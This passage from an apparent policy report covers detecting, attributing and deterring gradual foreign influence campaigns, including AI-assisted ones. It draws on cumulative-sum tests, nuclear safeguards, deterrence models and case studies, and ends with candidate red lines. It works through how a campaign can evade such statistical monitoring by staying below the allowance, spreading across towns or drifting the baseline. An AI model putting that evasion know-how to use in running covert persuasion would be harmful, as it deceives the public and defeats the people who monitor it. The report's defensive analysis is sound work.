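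A government that has just exposed one operation has reason to expect another, so it can start the running total at 2.5 instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation rise from 10.4 weeks to about 6.4, but makes false alarms a little more common, at one every 430 weeks.

### How an attacker can beat the test

The simplest way is to stay below the allowance. If the campaign adds only five posts a week, a quarter of a standard deviation, the test subtracts more each week than the campaign adds. The alarm then takes about 140 weeks, by a standard approximation. The government can lower the allowance, k. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the rise one wants to detect, but a small allowance makes the test slower to react to large rises. With k at 0.125, and the alarm threshold, h, raised to about 13 to keep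 false alarms as rare, the five-post campaign still takes about 80 weeks to find, and the twenty-post campaign takes 15 weeks instead of 10.

To stay that quiet, the attacker can publish only a quarter as many posts, but it can recover the lost volume by spreading the campaign out. If it adds a quarter of a standard deviation in each of ten towns, and different officials monitor each town separately, an alarm would take about 140 weeks in each town. If the towns vary independently and the government adds their figures together, the combined rise is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the wait falls to about 15 weeks. This is a strong argument for pooling data across towns and platforms. However, running more tests produces more false alarms. If the government monitors a hundred separate topics, each with a false alarm every 465 weeks, it will get a false alarm on one of them about every five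 weeks.

An attacker can also move the baseline. Suppose the government recalculates the average each month from the month before, and the campaign adds five weekly posts every month. The count is never more than a quarter of a standard deviation above the latest average, but after six months the campaign is publishing 30 extra posts a week. A fixed baseline from before the campaign would reveal the rise. But public interest in a law normally grows as the vote approaches, so a fixed baseline would also trigger alarms over real debate.

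Major events make this worse. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's data, messages about Gaza and Iran rose to about ten times their usual daily number on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. An allowance of half a standard deviation is too small to absorb that increase. The published waiting times also assume that each week varies independently of the last, but online arguments come in bursts. The test is better for guiding investigators than for deciding whom to punish.

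### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long had to worry that someone might remove a little material at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, and plans for both. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. The difference should be zero, but no one can measure tonnes of radioactive liquid and powder exactly.

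If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or more than 260 kilograms, which is enough for over thirty bombs. Specialists therefore developed "near-real-time accountancy", which draws up balances far more often and applies sequential tests, including Page's cumulative sum. If the plant balances its books monthly with the same percentage error, inspectors have a good chance of noticing an abrupt loss of about 22 kilograms. But someone who takes 8 kilograms over a year removes only a tenth of a standard deviation each month, which remains very hard to detect.

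A plant can build up a large discrepancy even when no one diverts material. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant were about 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. Officials later explained most of the gap by correcting their estimates of losses to waste and radioactive decay, and nobody showed that any of the plutonium had gone to weapons.

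Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and dust samples, so that a thief who stays within the measurement error still has to get material past a camera. The port government could do something similar by requiring verified identities in its consultation. The safeguards system also has a useful rule about uncertainty. Under the standard agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving theft, if it finds that inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place.

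Influence operations lack most of what makes nuclear safeguards work. Plutonium doesn't appear from nowhere, so a plant's records of it should balance, whereas the number of genuine posts about a port law can double in a week. States that accept safeguards also declare their plants and admit inspectors. No government has agreed to declare its fake accounts, so the neighbour wouldn't breach any commitment by staying silent or refusing to cooperate.

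### Who is behind a campaign?

Technical evidence connects accounts and websites to machines, companies or places. Investigators look at who registered a web address, where the site is hosted, when its operators work and what mistakes they make. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, linked the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network to a web company in Crimea. Evidence like this can identify the company that built a site without revealing who commissioned it.

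Intelligence agencies may learn that from intercepted messages or informants. But publishing the evidence can expose the source, so governments often announce a conclusion and ask people to trust it. Platforms can see login addresses and phone numbers, and AI companies can see what their customers typed, as the 2026 cases showed. These records identify the customer, but the customer may be a contractor with many clients.

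Front groups put more people between an official and a post. In 2020, people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a news site called Peace Data, whose invented editors recruited real freelance journalists, including Americans, who did not know whom they were working for. Such writers will honestly deny involvement if questioned, and their articles don't contain the mistakes a foreigner would make because locals wrote them. Facebook removed the operation's accounts after a tip from the FBI.

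For the port government, the chain might have four links: one operator ran the forty accounts, the operator worked for a particular firm, the firm worked for the neighbour's intelligence service, and the service ordered this campaign. If investigators are 90 percent sure of each link given the ones before it, they are only about 66 percent sure of the whole chain.

Attribution can take longer than the campaign. The Internet Research Agency organised the rival Houston rallies in May 2016. Facebook publicly disclosed the agency's advertisements in September 2017, ten months after the election, and American prosecutors indicted the agency in February 2018. With the same ten-month delay, the port government would not learn until the following July who had interfered with its September vote.

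Attribution can be much faster. On 20 October 2020, American voters received threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. American officials publicly blamed Iran the next evening. In October 2024, they took about a day to blame Russian operators for a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. Both cases involved a conspicuous act just before an election, when officials were already alert. Even then, naming individuals took longer. Prosecutors did not charge two Iranians over the 2020 operation until November 2021.

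### When better detection weakens deterrence

Finding more campaigns does not necessarily help a defender, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). Their model has several possible attackers and a defender who receives an unreliable signal of which one attacked. The defender wants to punish the attacker and nobody else, so it retaliates only if it is confident enough about who attacked.

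Suppose the port country's ministers will expel diplomats only when they are at least 85 percent sure the neighbour is responsible. Analysts bring them ten campaigns that look like the neighbour's work, and the neighbour ran nine of them. The ministers are 90 percent sure in each case, so they expel diplomats every time. A new detector then finds ten quieter campaigns. The neighbour ran only five of these, but the evidence looks the same as it did for the first ten. The ministers can now be only 70 percent sure in each case, because the neighbour ran 14 of the 20. They stop expelling anyone, so the neighbour escapes punishment even for the nine campaigns that previously led to expulsions.

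The harm comes from mixing weak cases with strong ones. If analysts can tell the two groups apart, ministers can keep acting on the original ten. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, and so does better detection if the attacker remains as easy to identify as before. Missing an attack even does less damage to deterrence than blaming the wrong state for it.

Looking for more certainty can also backfire. Suppose further work on the original ten campaigns shows that five are certainly the neighbour's, while the other five are only 80 percent likely to be. The ministers now act on five cases instead of ten, so they no longer punish an innocent state, but four of the neighbour's nine campaigns go unpunished. This is a reason to decide in advance how much evidence each response requires, so that a mild response remains available at 80 percent.

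In this model, a state that becomes more aggressive also encourages others to attack, because the defender then suspects that state more and the others less. If a port government blames its neighbour for every fake account, any third country that wants to interfere can do so with less risk of being blamed. AI probably strengthens this effect by making it easier to imitate another state's style.

### Will AI make confident attribution impossible?

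In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list "Confident attribution becomes impossible" among the ways deterrence could fail. They argue that satellites and nuclear forensics would identify a country that launched a nuclear attack, but that AI might lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological agents. They add that AI-generated disinformation could obscure who was responsible for an attack. They present all this as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

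AI does remove some clues. A good language model seldom makes mistakes like the machine-translated name at the Burke Institute that pointed to a Slavic original. AI also lets campaigns run with smaller staffs, which leaves fewer people who might talk, and open-weight models leave no prompts for an AI company to read.

Other evidence survives because the people running a campaign still have to rent servers, pay for accounts, report to superiors and collect salaries, all of which leave records however well the posts are written. Operators who used ChatGPT for their office work created new evidence against themselves. Investigators can also use AI, for instance to compare thousands of sites or read a large leak quickly.

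The 2026 exposures show that investigators can still confidently attribute AI-assisted campaigns, at least to a country or a company. They are weaker evidence of how often attribution succeeds, because nobody can count the campaigns that investigators missed. The campaigns they are most likely to miss are small, quiet operations that a few careful people run on their own computers, with separate infrastructure for each part. To counter these, a government may have to rely on intelligence it can't publish.

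### Who does this work?

The United States had several offices to detect and attribute foreign influence campaigns in 2024 and dismantled most of them in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Department of Homeland Security put on leave the cybersecurity staff who worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that the work was redundant or had led to censorship of Americans.

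Those announcements did not create a replacement office, but Gabbard said that other parts of her organisation, including the National Intelligence Council, would absorb the center's core functions. American intelligence agencies can still collect evidence about foreign campaigns. The closures mainly removed the people who combined that evidence and passed it to platforms, local election officials and the public. That work allowed officials to respond within a day in October 2024.

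France has kept VIGINUM, an agency it set up in 2021 that publishes detailed technical reports. Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency in 2022, and the European Union's diplomatic service also tracks foreign information manipulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to connect such work across the EU. Many national offices for hybrid threats are much weaker, which Csernatoni and Wanless blame on poor awareness elsewhere in government and competition between departments. Such divisions particularly weaken a cumulative test, because police, customs and election officials may each see only a part of the campaign that looks harmless by itself.

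Much of the public evidence in 2026 has come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which choose what to investigate and what to publish. Journalists and research groups supply more, but they can't see login records or prompts. Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed "AI Influence Observatory" to combine anonymised signals from platforms and AI companies with reports from civil society. It would issue quick warnings that rate each incident by its likely harm and investigators' confidence about its origin. That could solve the problem of the ten separately monitored towns, if companies agreed to share the data. But delegates from UN member states would sit on its board, and some of those states run influence campaigns themselves.

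## Which responses have deterred or slowed gradual campaigns?

If the port government is confident by August that the neighbour is running the campaign, it can publish what it knows, penalise the people involved, break into the operators' systems, put pressure on the neighbour elsewhere, or make sure the vote goes ahead regardless. Governments have tried all of these responses. They have interrupted several campaigns but clearly ended very few.

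### Naming the state responsible

Public attribution makes an operation harder to deny. People who were unknowingly helping can stop, and hesitant allies find it easier to join a response. Attribution costs little, but it can reveal an intelligence source, and a wrong accusation is hard to take back. In *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, a crisis playbook for the Council on Foreign Relations, Diaz argues that each timely attribution raises the cost of the next attack.

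Britain's response to the Salisbury poisoning is a common example. In March 2018, Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former double agent living in England. Britain blamed Russia within days, and more than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian officials. Britain later charged two suspects and exposed other operations by the same service. In RUSI's *Deterring Kremlin Grey Zone Aggression Against NATO*, Joe Morley-Davies treats this as a success because the whole government gave one message, supported it with evidence that outsiders could check, and kept adding to it.

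The expulsions disrupted Russian intelligence networks, but they didn't deter Russia for long. Diaz cites a count of 151 confirmed acts of Russian-directed industrial sabotage in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. The full-scale war in Ukraine had changed Russia's aims by then, so the count doesn't prove that the 2018 response achieved nothing. The response may have changed Russia's methods, since an intelligence service with fewer officers in Europe has more reason to recruit local criminals.

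Exposing a campaign can even help the people who run it. The Washington-based Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2026) argues that Russia rewards its intelligence services for initiative, so officers can present exposure as proof that they matter. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that helped run the Doppelganger campaign, support this. Doppelganger imitated the websites of news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*. Thomas Rid found in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the company presented Western reports about the campaign to its government clients as evidence of success.

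### Sanctions and indictments

The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, and the United States did the same in March 2024. That September, American prosecutors seized 32 web addresses that the Doppelganger campaign used, but the campaign continued at new ones.

In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions framework specifically for Russia's hybrid activities, including sabotage, cyberattacks and information manipulation. It allows governments to freeze the assets of those responsible and ban them from travelling to the EU. The EU first used it in December 2024, against 16 people and three organisations, including members of a Russian military intelligence unit and people behind the Doppelganger disinformation campaign. In May 2025 the EU widened it to cover ships, property and communications networks, as well as banks that support such activity. By the end of 2025 the EU had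 listed more than 50 people and 17 organisations.

Sanctions like these are easy to use because they do little harm to the countries imposing them, but they may also do little harm to an intelligence officer with no European bank account. Companies that need European customers have more to lose, but they can adapt. When the EU sanctioned the web host Stark Industries in May 2025, the security firm Recorded Future found that the company had begun moving its internet addresses to other businesses before the sanctions took effect. The EU has also sanctioned commentators living in Europe, and critics object that this punishes speech without a trial.

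Indictments require evidence strong enough for a court, and a trial can reveal how investigators obtained it. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 people and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's interference in the 2016 election. One of the companies hired American lawyers and demanded to see the evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges against it in March 2020, partly because they feared it would pass sensitive information to Russia. American authorities could not arrest the individual defendants, though the defendants could no longer safely travel to countries that might extradite them.

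None of these measures gave the Social Design Agency a clear way to earn relief by stopping, and a contractor already under sanctions risks little more by continuing the same work for another year.

### Disrupting the operators

On 6 November 2018, the day of the American midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut the Internet Research Agency off from the internet. The Washington Post reported the operation the following February and said the disruption lasted until a day or so after the vote. President Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had approved it. In the weeks before the election, Cyber Command had also messaged individual Russian operatives to tell them the United States had identified them.

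A news site linked to the agency said that the attack had damaged some equipment but had failed overall, while some American officials credited it with protecting the election, and neither side was impartial. The blackout may have prevented a last-minute rumour about the count, but the agency had months to influence voters before election day.

The agency kept operating. In March 2020 Facebook removed accounts that Ghanaians and Nigerians had run on behalf of people linked to the agency, and later that year Peace Data, a fake news site also linked to the agency, recruited real journalists. American pressure may have led the agency to outsource, which was slower and gave it less control but made its work harder to trace.

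How long disruption lasts depends on how quickly operators can rebuild. Suppose a defender needs five days to find and disable an operation each time it returns. If the operators need ten days to rebuild, the operation is offline two-thirds of the time. If AI cuts rebuilding to two days, the operation is offline only 29 percent of the time, even though the defender works just as fast. Disruption therefore works better against trusted personas, which take longer to rebuild, than against websites that software can copy in an afternoon.

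### Should states stop trying to deter?

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that deterrence is the wrong strategy for cyber operations below the level of armed attack. Deterrence suits nuclear weapons because a single use is a disaster, so success means they are never used. In cyberspace, states are in constant contact through networks with many changing weaknesses, which they can exploit for gain without threats or fighting. A state that waits for an attack before deciding on a penalty gives its opponent the initiative.

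They recommend persistence instead. A defender should keep trying to find weaknesses before its opponents do, fix its own, and disrupt hostile campaigns close to their source. The strategy is working if opponents' cumulative gains shrink, even if an attack occasionally succeeds. Through repeated contact, each side may learn which actions the other will tolerate. Cyber Command adopted a version of this approach, called "persistent engagement", in 2018. Goldman and Harknett had both worked with the command.

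This view is more realistic about small attacks than a promise to prevent all of them, but it differs from deterrence less than it seems to. Operators who expect to lose their accounts every month have less reason to create them, which is deterrence by denial. The strategy also applies imperfectly to public debate, where a campaign may rely on a local researcher who doesn't know that her employer is a front, and a defender can't disable her as it would a server.

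Critics worry most about escalation. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, has warned that if both sides see their own operations as defensive, each may respond to the other with something stronger. Breaking into a foreign network can also look like preparation for a worse attack. There is no public evidence that the 2018 operation caused a dangerous Russian response, but one brief operation against a propaganda company is a weak test of a strategy of constant operations against many targets.

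### Pressure somewhere else

A defender can also respond in a different area where it is stronger, which strategists call horizontal escalation. For example, the port government might respond to the forged recording by restricting the neighbour's state-owned company. Vertical escalation means responding more forcefully in the same dispute. *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* (Green, Hicks and colleagues, 2017), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that opponents usually find vertical threats more believable. It suggests making a horizontal threat more credible by connecting it to the offence. China would be more likely to believe a US threat to sanction companies dredging disputed reefs than a threat to impose general tariffs over those reefs. The United States did restrict exports to 24 Chinese companies for helping to build artificial islands,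 but only in August 2020, when most of the construction was finished.

Morley-Davies wants NATO countries to prepare more aggressive options, including information campaigns inside Russia about corruption and casualties. He doesn't want them to copy Russian methods, because Russia has more practice with those. To the objection that aggressive options risk escalation, he replies that the Kremlin usually backs down when a stronger rival escalates. But CEPA sees a bias towards escalation in the Russian services, because they gain from showing that they have acted, whether or not the action achieves anything.

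Turkey's experience doesn't fully fit either view. After Turkey, the weaker country, shot down a Russian warplane in November 2015, Russia avoided a military clash but banned package holidays to Turkey and many Turkish food imports. It began lifting these restrictions after Turkey's president expressed regret the following June.

### Would voters support retaliation?

Public opinion can make it politically easier or harder for a government to retaliate. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) reports survey experiments on how Americans react to election interference. In March and April 2018, 2,948 adults read about an imagined 2024 presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan either stayed out or interfered to varying degrees. According to Stanford IRiSS, a research institute, one group read about a foreign endorsement, while another read that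 the country had also threatened consequences if its candidate lost.

According to figures on Election Law Blog, 5 percent of participants disapproved of the country's behaviour when it stayed out of the election. Disapproval was 35 percentage points higher when the country endorsed a candidate and 52 points higher when it also made a threat.

Despite this disapproval, participants were divided over punishment. They were more likely to want retaliation when the foreign country helped the other party than when it helped their own. They rejected military responses even when the interference targeted their own party. In later experiments, Tomz and Weeks found that most voters condoned their own side's attempts to get foreign help.

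People may react differently to a real election, and American politics is unusually polarised. Still, the port government should expect opponents of the law to see sanctions as an attempt to discredit them. Its own supporters may want a strong response, but their support won't persuade the neighbour that the whole country backs one. Countries usually rebuild relations after a failed attempt to interfere in an election, says Dov Levin, a political scientist who studies such interventions, in HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*.

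### Making the campaign fail

Denial depends less on public anger because it doesn't require a government to punish anyone. In France's 2017 presidential election, for example, Emmanuel Macron's campaign expected hackers, so it planted false documents in its own accounts to waste their time and make anything they published less believable. Two days before the run-off, someone posted a large collection of the campaign's emails online. The electoral commission asked the media not to publish the contents, and French outlets largely complied. Macron won with 66 percent of the vote, but he had been about twenty points ahead in the polls and would probably have won without these precautions.

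Moldova faced a longer campaign. In October 2024 its voters approved a constitutional commitment to joining the EU by only about 10,000 votes, after police reported a large vote-buying scheme funded from Russia. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, police carried out hundreds of searches and detained dozens of people suspected of planning unrest. The governing pro-EU party won just over half the vote. The interference continued for at least a year after the government first exposed it, so exposure didn't deter it. The searches and detentions may have limited the damage, though no one knows how the party would have done without them.

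Governments can also warn people before they encounter a false claim, a practice called prebunking. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation techniques. Viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising the techniques soon afterwards, and each view cost as little as five US cents. A small country could afford this, but the improvement is modest, and recognising manipulation in a quiz is easier than resisting it in an argument with an AI persona posing as a friendly neighbour.

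Morley-Davies suggests using Britain's emergency phone alerts to warn people about developing operations. He cites the intelligence that the United States and Britain released before Russia invaded Ukraine, which made the war harder for Russia to justify but did not prevent it. People who are warned every week that the neighbour is deceiving them may stop listening or begin to distrust genuine local critics. Much of the expense of resilience also falls on companies, local officials and journalists who may not see the benefit.

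### Could small attacks show that deterrence works?

The political scientists J. Andrés Gannon, Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Peter Schram think that gray-zone attacks are partly a sign of successful deterrence. A state that could use more force may choose a small attack because it is the most efficient way to get what it wants, in which case a greater risk of war should not change its choice. If the state would prefer to use more force but fears war, it should hold back more where that risk is greater.

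An invented example illustrates the argument. An attacker chooses between covert influence, armed proxies and open invasion. It would lose 40 points in a war with the defender's allies, so it values each option at the gain minus 40 times the chance of war. Covert influence carries no risk of war.

| Option | Gain | Value if allies are firmly committed | Value if allies are partly committed | Value if allies are barely committed |
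|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Armed proxies | 5 | −3 (20% chance of war) | 3 (5%) | 4.2 (2%) |
| Open invasion | 10 | −26 (90%) | 2 (20%) | 8 (5%) |

The attacker chooses covert influence against the well-protected country, proxies against the partly protected one, and invasion against the country that allies are least likely to defend. It resorts to covert influence because deterrence has ruled out the options it would have preferred.

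*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022), a summary that Gannon, Gartzke, Lindsay and Schram helped write, compares this prediction with 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018. Russia's actions were less intense against NATO members. It might use special forces against countries with weak protection, but it turned to cyberattacks or election interference where it faced a stronger deterrent. Estonia, a NATO member, suffered cyberattacks in 2007, while Russia openly invaded Georgia the following year. The summary places Ukraine between the two because Russia disguised its role there in 2014 and NATO cared more about Ukraine than about Georgia.

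The ranking of Georgia and Ukraine depends on what counts as intensity. Russia acted more openly in Georgia, but the 2008 war there killed about 850 people, while the fighting in eastern Ukraine had killed about 14,000 by the end of 2021. NATO members also differ from non-members in wealth, institutions and the number of Russian-backed separatists on their territory, and any of these might explain why Russia treats them differently. The data provide stronger support for the claim that alliances push Russia towards weaker methods than for a precise ranking of countries.

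The argument also implies that better defence against proxies can make invasion more likely. In the example, if the partly protected country becomes better at fighting proxies and the attacker's gain from using them falls from 5 to 3.5, proxies are worth 1.5 to the attacker, less than the 2 it expects from invasion. In January 2022, *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2022) argued that Russia was considering open war because Ukraine had become better at resisting separatists and subversion. Russia invaded five weeks later.

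That timing is striking, but Russia may have had other reasons to invade, including a mistaken belief that it would win quickly. Gannon and colleagues conclude that a defender may have to tolerate some gray-zone conflict if it mainly wants to avoid war. If it wants to deny its opponent further gains, it should resist small attacks while preparing for larger ones. In the example, raising the chance that an invasion leads to war from 20 to 25 percent makes invasion worth nothing to the attacker, so it keeps using proxies. The danger of provoking an invasion is much smaller for the port government, because few states that fail to delay a port law would consider invading instead.

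### Confrontations at sea

Green and colleagues studied nine cases of Chinese pressure in the seas of East Asia between 2009 and the mid-2010s. These cases provide some of the best evidence about how defenders' choices affect gradual campaigns. The table combines two disputes over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

| Case | What the defender did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, 2009 | Sent it back within days with a destroyer | American surveillance continued |
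| Senkaku Islands, 2010 and 2012 | The United States backed Japan | Japan kept control |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | The Philippines withdrew its ships, and the United States avoided threats | China took control |
| Chinese air defence zone over the East China Sea, 2013 | The United States kept flying through it without following China's rules | The zone remained, but China didn't enforce it by force |
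| Second Thomas Shoal, 2014 | The Philippines resupplied its garrison with American help | The garrison stayed |
| Chinese oil rig in waters Vietnam claims, 2014 | Vietnam sent dozens of ships to disrupt it for weeks | China withdrew the rig early |
| Dangerous flying near an American patrol plane, 2014 | Continued the flights | American surveillance continued |
| Artificial islands in the Spratlys, from 2013 | The United States protested but threatened nothing | China built them |

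Defenders that held their position usually did so by continuing the activity China wanted them to stop, which left China to choose between using force and accepting that its pressure had failed. The Philippines did not keep this up at Scarborough Shoal. In the Spratlys, China was building on reefs it already controlled, so the United States could have interfered only by starting a confrontation. Green and colleagues conclude that governments should make fewer but clearer commitments and accept some risk in defending them. They quote Richard Betts, who compares ambiguous warnings to a yellow traffic light, which tempts some drivers to speed up.

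These cases have other explanations too. China said that the oil rig had finished its work, and a typhoon was approaching. The American navy was also much stronger than most governments' tools against influence operations. But the port government could do something similar to sending the ship back by repairing the consultation, exposing the fake newspaper and holding the September vote on schedule. The neighbour could then delay the vote only by doing something more conspicuous.

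Several of the successes did not last. The Pentagon said in 2023 that it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. At Second Thomas Shoal, Chinese ships began using water cannon against supply boats, and in June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash. In July 2024 China and the Philippines reached an arrangement that allowed supplies through. The outcome at the shoal would therefore count as a success in 2014, a failure ten years later, and a partial success after the arrangement.

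### When a subversion campaign stopped

Kastner and Wohlforth's history of great-power subversion, *A Measure Short of War*, covers centuries of rivals interfering in one another's politics. In their account, subversion grows and shrinks with the powers' wider relationship. A state that wants something from its rival has a reason to limit subversion, because it has much more to lose than a state that expects only hostility.

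In the 1920s, Britain could put pressure on the Soviet Union by threatening to end their trade agreement. In that agreement, signed in 1921, the Soviet government promised to refrain from hostile propaganda, especially in Asia. In 1923 Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, accused the Soviet Union of breaking the promise and threatened to cancel the agreement. The Soviet government made several concessions and renewed its promise, but it didn't give up supporting revolution abroad. After further disputes, including one over Soviet money for striking British miners, Britain carried out its threat and broke off relations in 1927, which left it with less to withhold in later disputes.

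The American response to a Soviet disinformation campaign in the 1980s comes closer to a clear success. In 1983 an Indian newspaper published an anonymous letter claiming that the American military had created AIDS. Soviet media revived the story in 1985 and spread it to dozens of countries. An American government group tracked the story and publicly rebutted it, and American officials warned that it could harm scientific cooperation on the disease. In October 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev argued about Soviet disinformation. Soviet scientists publicly rejected the AIDS story that autumn, and it largely disappeared from Soviet media, although other false stories continued.

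Exposure alone had not stopped the AIDS campaign in its first years. By 1987 Gorbachev wanted arms agreements and better relations with the West, and he would lose little by dropping one false story. The American demand was narrow, and anyone who read Soviet newspapers could check whether the story had stopped. Doppelganger continued, but the conditions for stopping it were much worse. Russia was already at war in Ukraine and under heavy sanctions, its contractors earned money by producing more, and dropping the campaign would have brought little relief.

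The size of the penalty mattered less than one might expect in slowing or stopping these campaigns. The Soviet AIDS story ended when the country's leaders had something to gain from restraint. At sea, China failed when defenders kept going and China did not want to use force. Both patterns come from a few cases, and the first could mean only that campaigns end when relations improve for other reasons.

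### What a simulation can add

Researchers can't rerun past campaigns with a different response, so some use simulations. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) simulated a cyberattack on essential services such as ports and power plants, in which the defender chose one of five measures or did nothing. They generated 1,000 versions of the scenario, varying the cost of each measure, the damage from an attack and the effect on the attacker. They based the ranges for these values on published research and on adjustments by seven analysts, mostly junior.

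In one set of runs, each measure had an estimated chance of dissuading the attacker. Restricting the attacker's access to the defender's markets was most often the best option, but the published inputs don't seem to support that ranking. With those inputs at their average values, market restrictions would leave the defender with about $420 million in costs and expected damage, compared with about $250 million for sharing intelligence with allies.

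In another set, both sides knew each other's costs and gains and chose their best option.

| Defender's choice | Times chosen | Attacks that still happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence with allies | 712 | 15 |
| Market restrictions | 110 | 0 |
| Cyber resilience across society | 99 | 1 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 79 | 3 |
| Publicly announcing likely responses | 0 | 0 |

An attack occurred in only 19 of the simulation's 1,000 runs, but this doesn't mean that sharing intelligence deters 98 percent of attacks. The simulated defender can pick the least burdensome measure that will stop an attack because it knows exactly what the attacker wants, which real governments don't. The simulation also treats the attacker's gain as equal to the defender's loss and covers a single attack, so it can't show how small acts accumulate.

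The model is more useful for identifying which uncertainties matter. For four of the five measures, the result depended most on how likely the attacker was to go ahead anyway. Measures based on threats were among the best in some runs and the worst in others, because they do nothing to limit the damage if the attacker ignores them. A government choosing between a threat and better defences therefore needs to know how the other side makes decisions, and cases such as Doppelganger show that this is hard to guess from outside.

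### Why success is hard to prove

If the port campaign went quiet after the government imposed sanctions, the sanctions might not be the reason. Influence campaigns often follow a political calendar. The neighbour has little reason to keep arguing about the port law after the vote, and it may keep the accounts for the next election. Governments also tend to respond when activity is unusually high, so activity would often fall afterwards even if they did nothing.

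Reports of cable damage in the Baltic Sea became rarer after Finland and NATO responded more firmly, but deterrence is only one possible explanation. According to Diaz, a Chinese-flagged ship implicated in breaking a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in 2023 escaped because the authorities had no agreed response. After a power cable was damaged in December 2024, Finland boarded a suspect tanker the next day. NATO started extra patrols in January 2025, and the decline in reports lasted most of the year, until Finland seized another ship on 31 December. The boarding and patrols may have deterred saboteurs, but they may also have made captains more careful with their anchors, since some of the earlier damage could have been accidental.

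The number of detected operations can also fall because a campaign has become harder to detect. Suppose the neighbour runs about 20 operations a year and investigators detect 60 percent of them, or 12. After the government imposes sanctions, the operators move to open-weight models and smaller platforms, where investigators detect only 30 percent. If investigators now find six, they may report that activity has halved, although the neighbour is still running about 20. The United States closed several of its offices for tracking foreign influence in 2025, which makes any later fall in reported American cases similarly hard to interpret.

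Governments could test their responses better without waiting for perfect evidence. Before imposing sanctions, the port government could write down what it expects to change and by when, then check afterwards whether the operators have moved to other platforms. If several allies planned the same response, they could stagger their start dates by a few months so that researchers could compare the results. Leaks from the attacking side would help most, because only the operators know whether they stopped out of fear, ran out of money or had already finished. This is why the leaked Social Design Agency documents are valuable. They describe a contractor that treated being caught as good publicity.

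## What red lines could be drawn for AI influence operations?

The American demand that the Soviet Union drop its AIDS story was narrow and easy to check. A red line for AI influence operations needs the same qualities. A government could base one on a forbidden act, a protected target or period, a measured effect, a running count of acts, or the abilities of an AI model.

### Five kinds of line

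The table scores each kind of line on whether it avoids being arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, the four weaknesses that invite a fait accompli. The last column shows whether a breach would be serious and rare enough that the defender would rather respond than let it pass. The scores are judgements about typical cases.

| Kind of line | Non-arbitrary | Precise | Verifiable | Complete | Worth enforcing |
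|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, such as impersonating an election official | Good: nobody has an honest reason to do it | Good: the real official can say whether a message is genuine | Fair: the forgery is easy to prove, but its sponsor isn't | Poor: every other act stays open | Good: it is rare, and few voters would defend it |
| Protected target or period, such as vote counting or the last six weeks of a campaign | Fair: vote counting is a natural limit, but six weeks isn't | Good: a government can list systems and dates | Fair: a break-in leaves traces, but they may not name a sponsor | Poor: a slow campaign can finish before the period starts | Good: little time remains to repair the damage |
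| Measured effect, such as changing a result | Good: this is the harm people care about | Poor: experts disagree on how to measure it | Poor: a decisive shift can be too small for polls | Good: it covers every method | Fair: the harm is grave, but proof comes too late |
| Cumulative count of attributed acts | Poor: ten acts are no more natural a limit than nine | Fair: the list can be clear, but operators can split one act into several | Fair: the defender has to attribute each act | Fair: it covers many methods, but only listed ones | Good: the total can justify a response that no single act would |
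| Model capability | Poor: persuasiveness rises without an obvious step | Poor: words like "substantially" have no number | Fair: a company can test its own models, but outsiders often can't | Poor: a campaign can use a weaker model | Poor: owning a persuasive model harms nobody |

A ban on impersonating election officials would make a good red line. State-run personas posing as citizens are too common to punish every time, so it makes more sense to count them.

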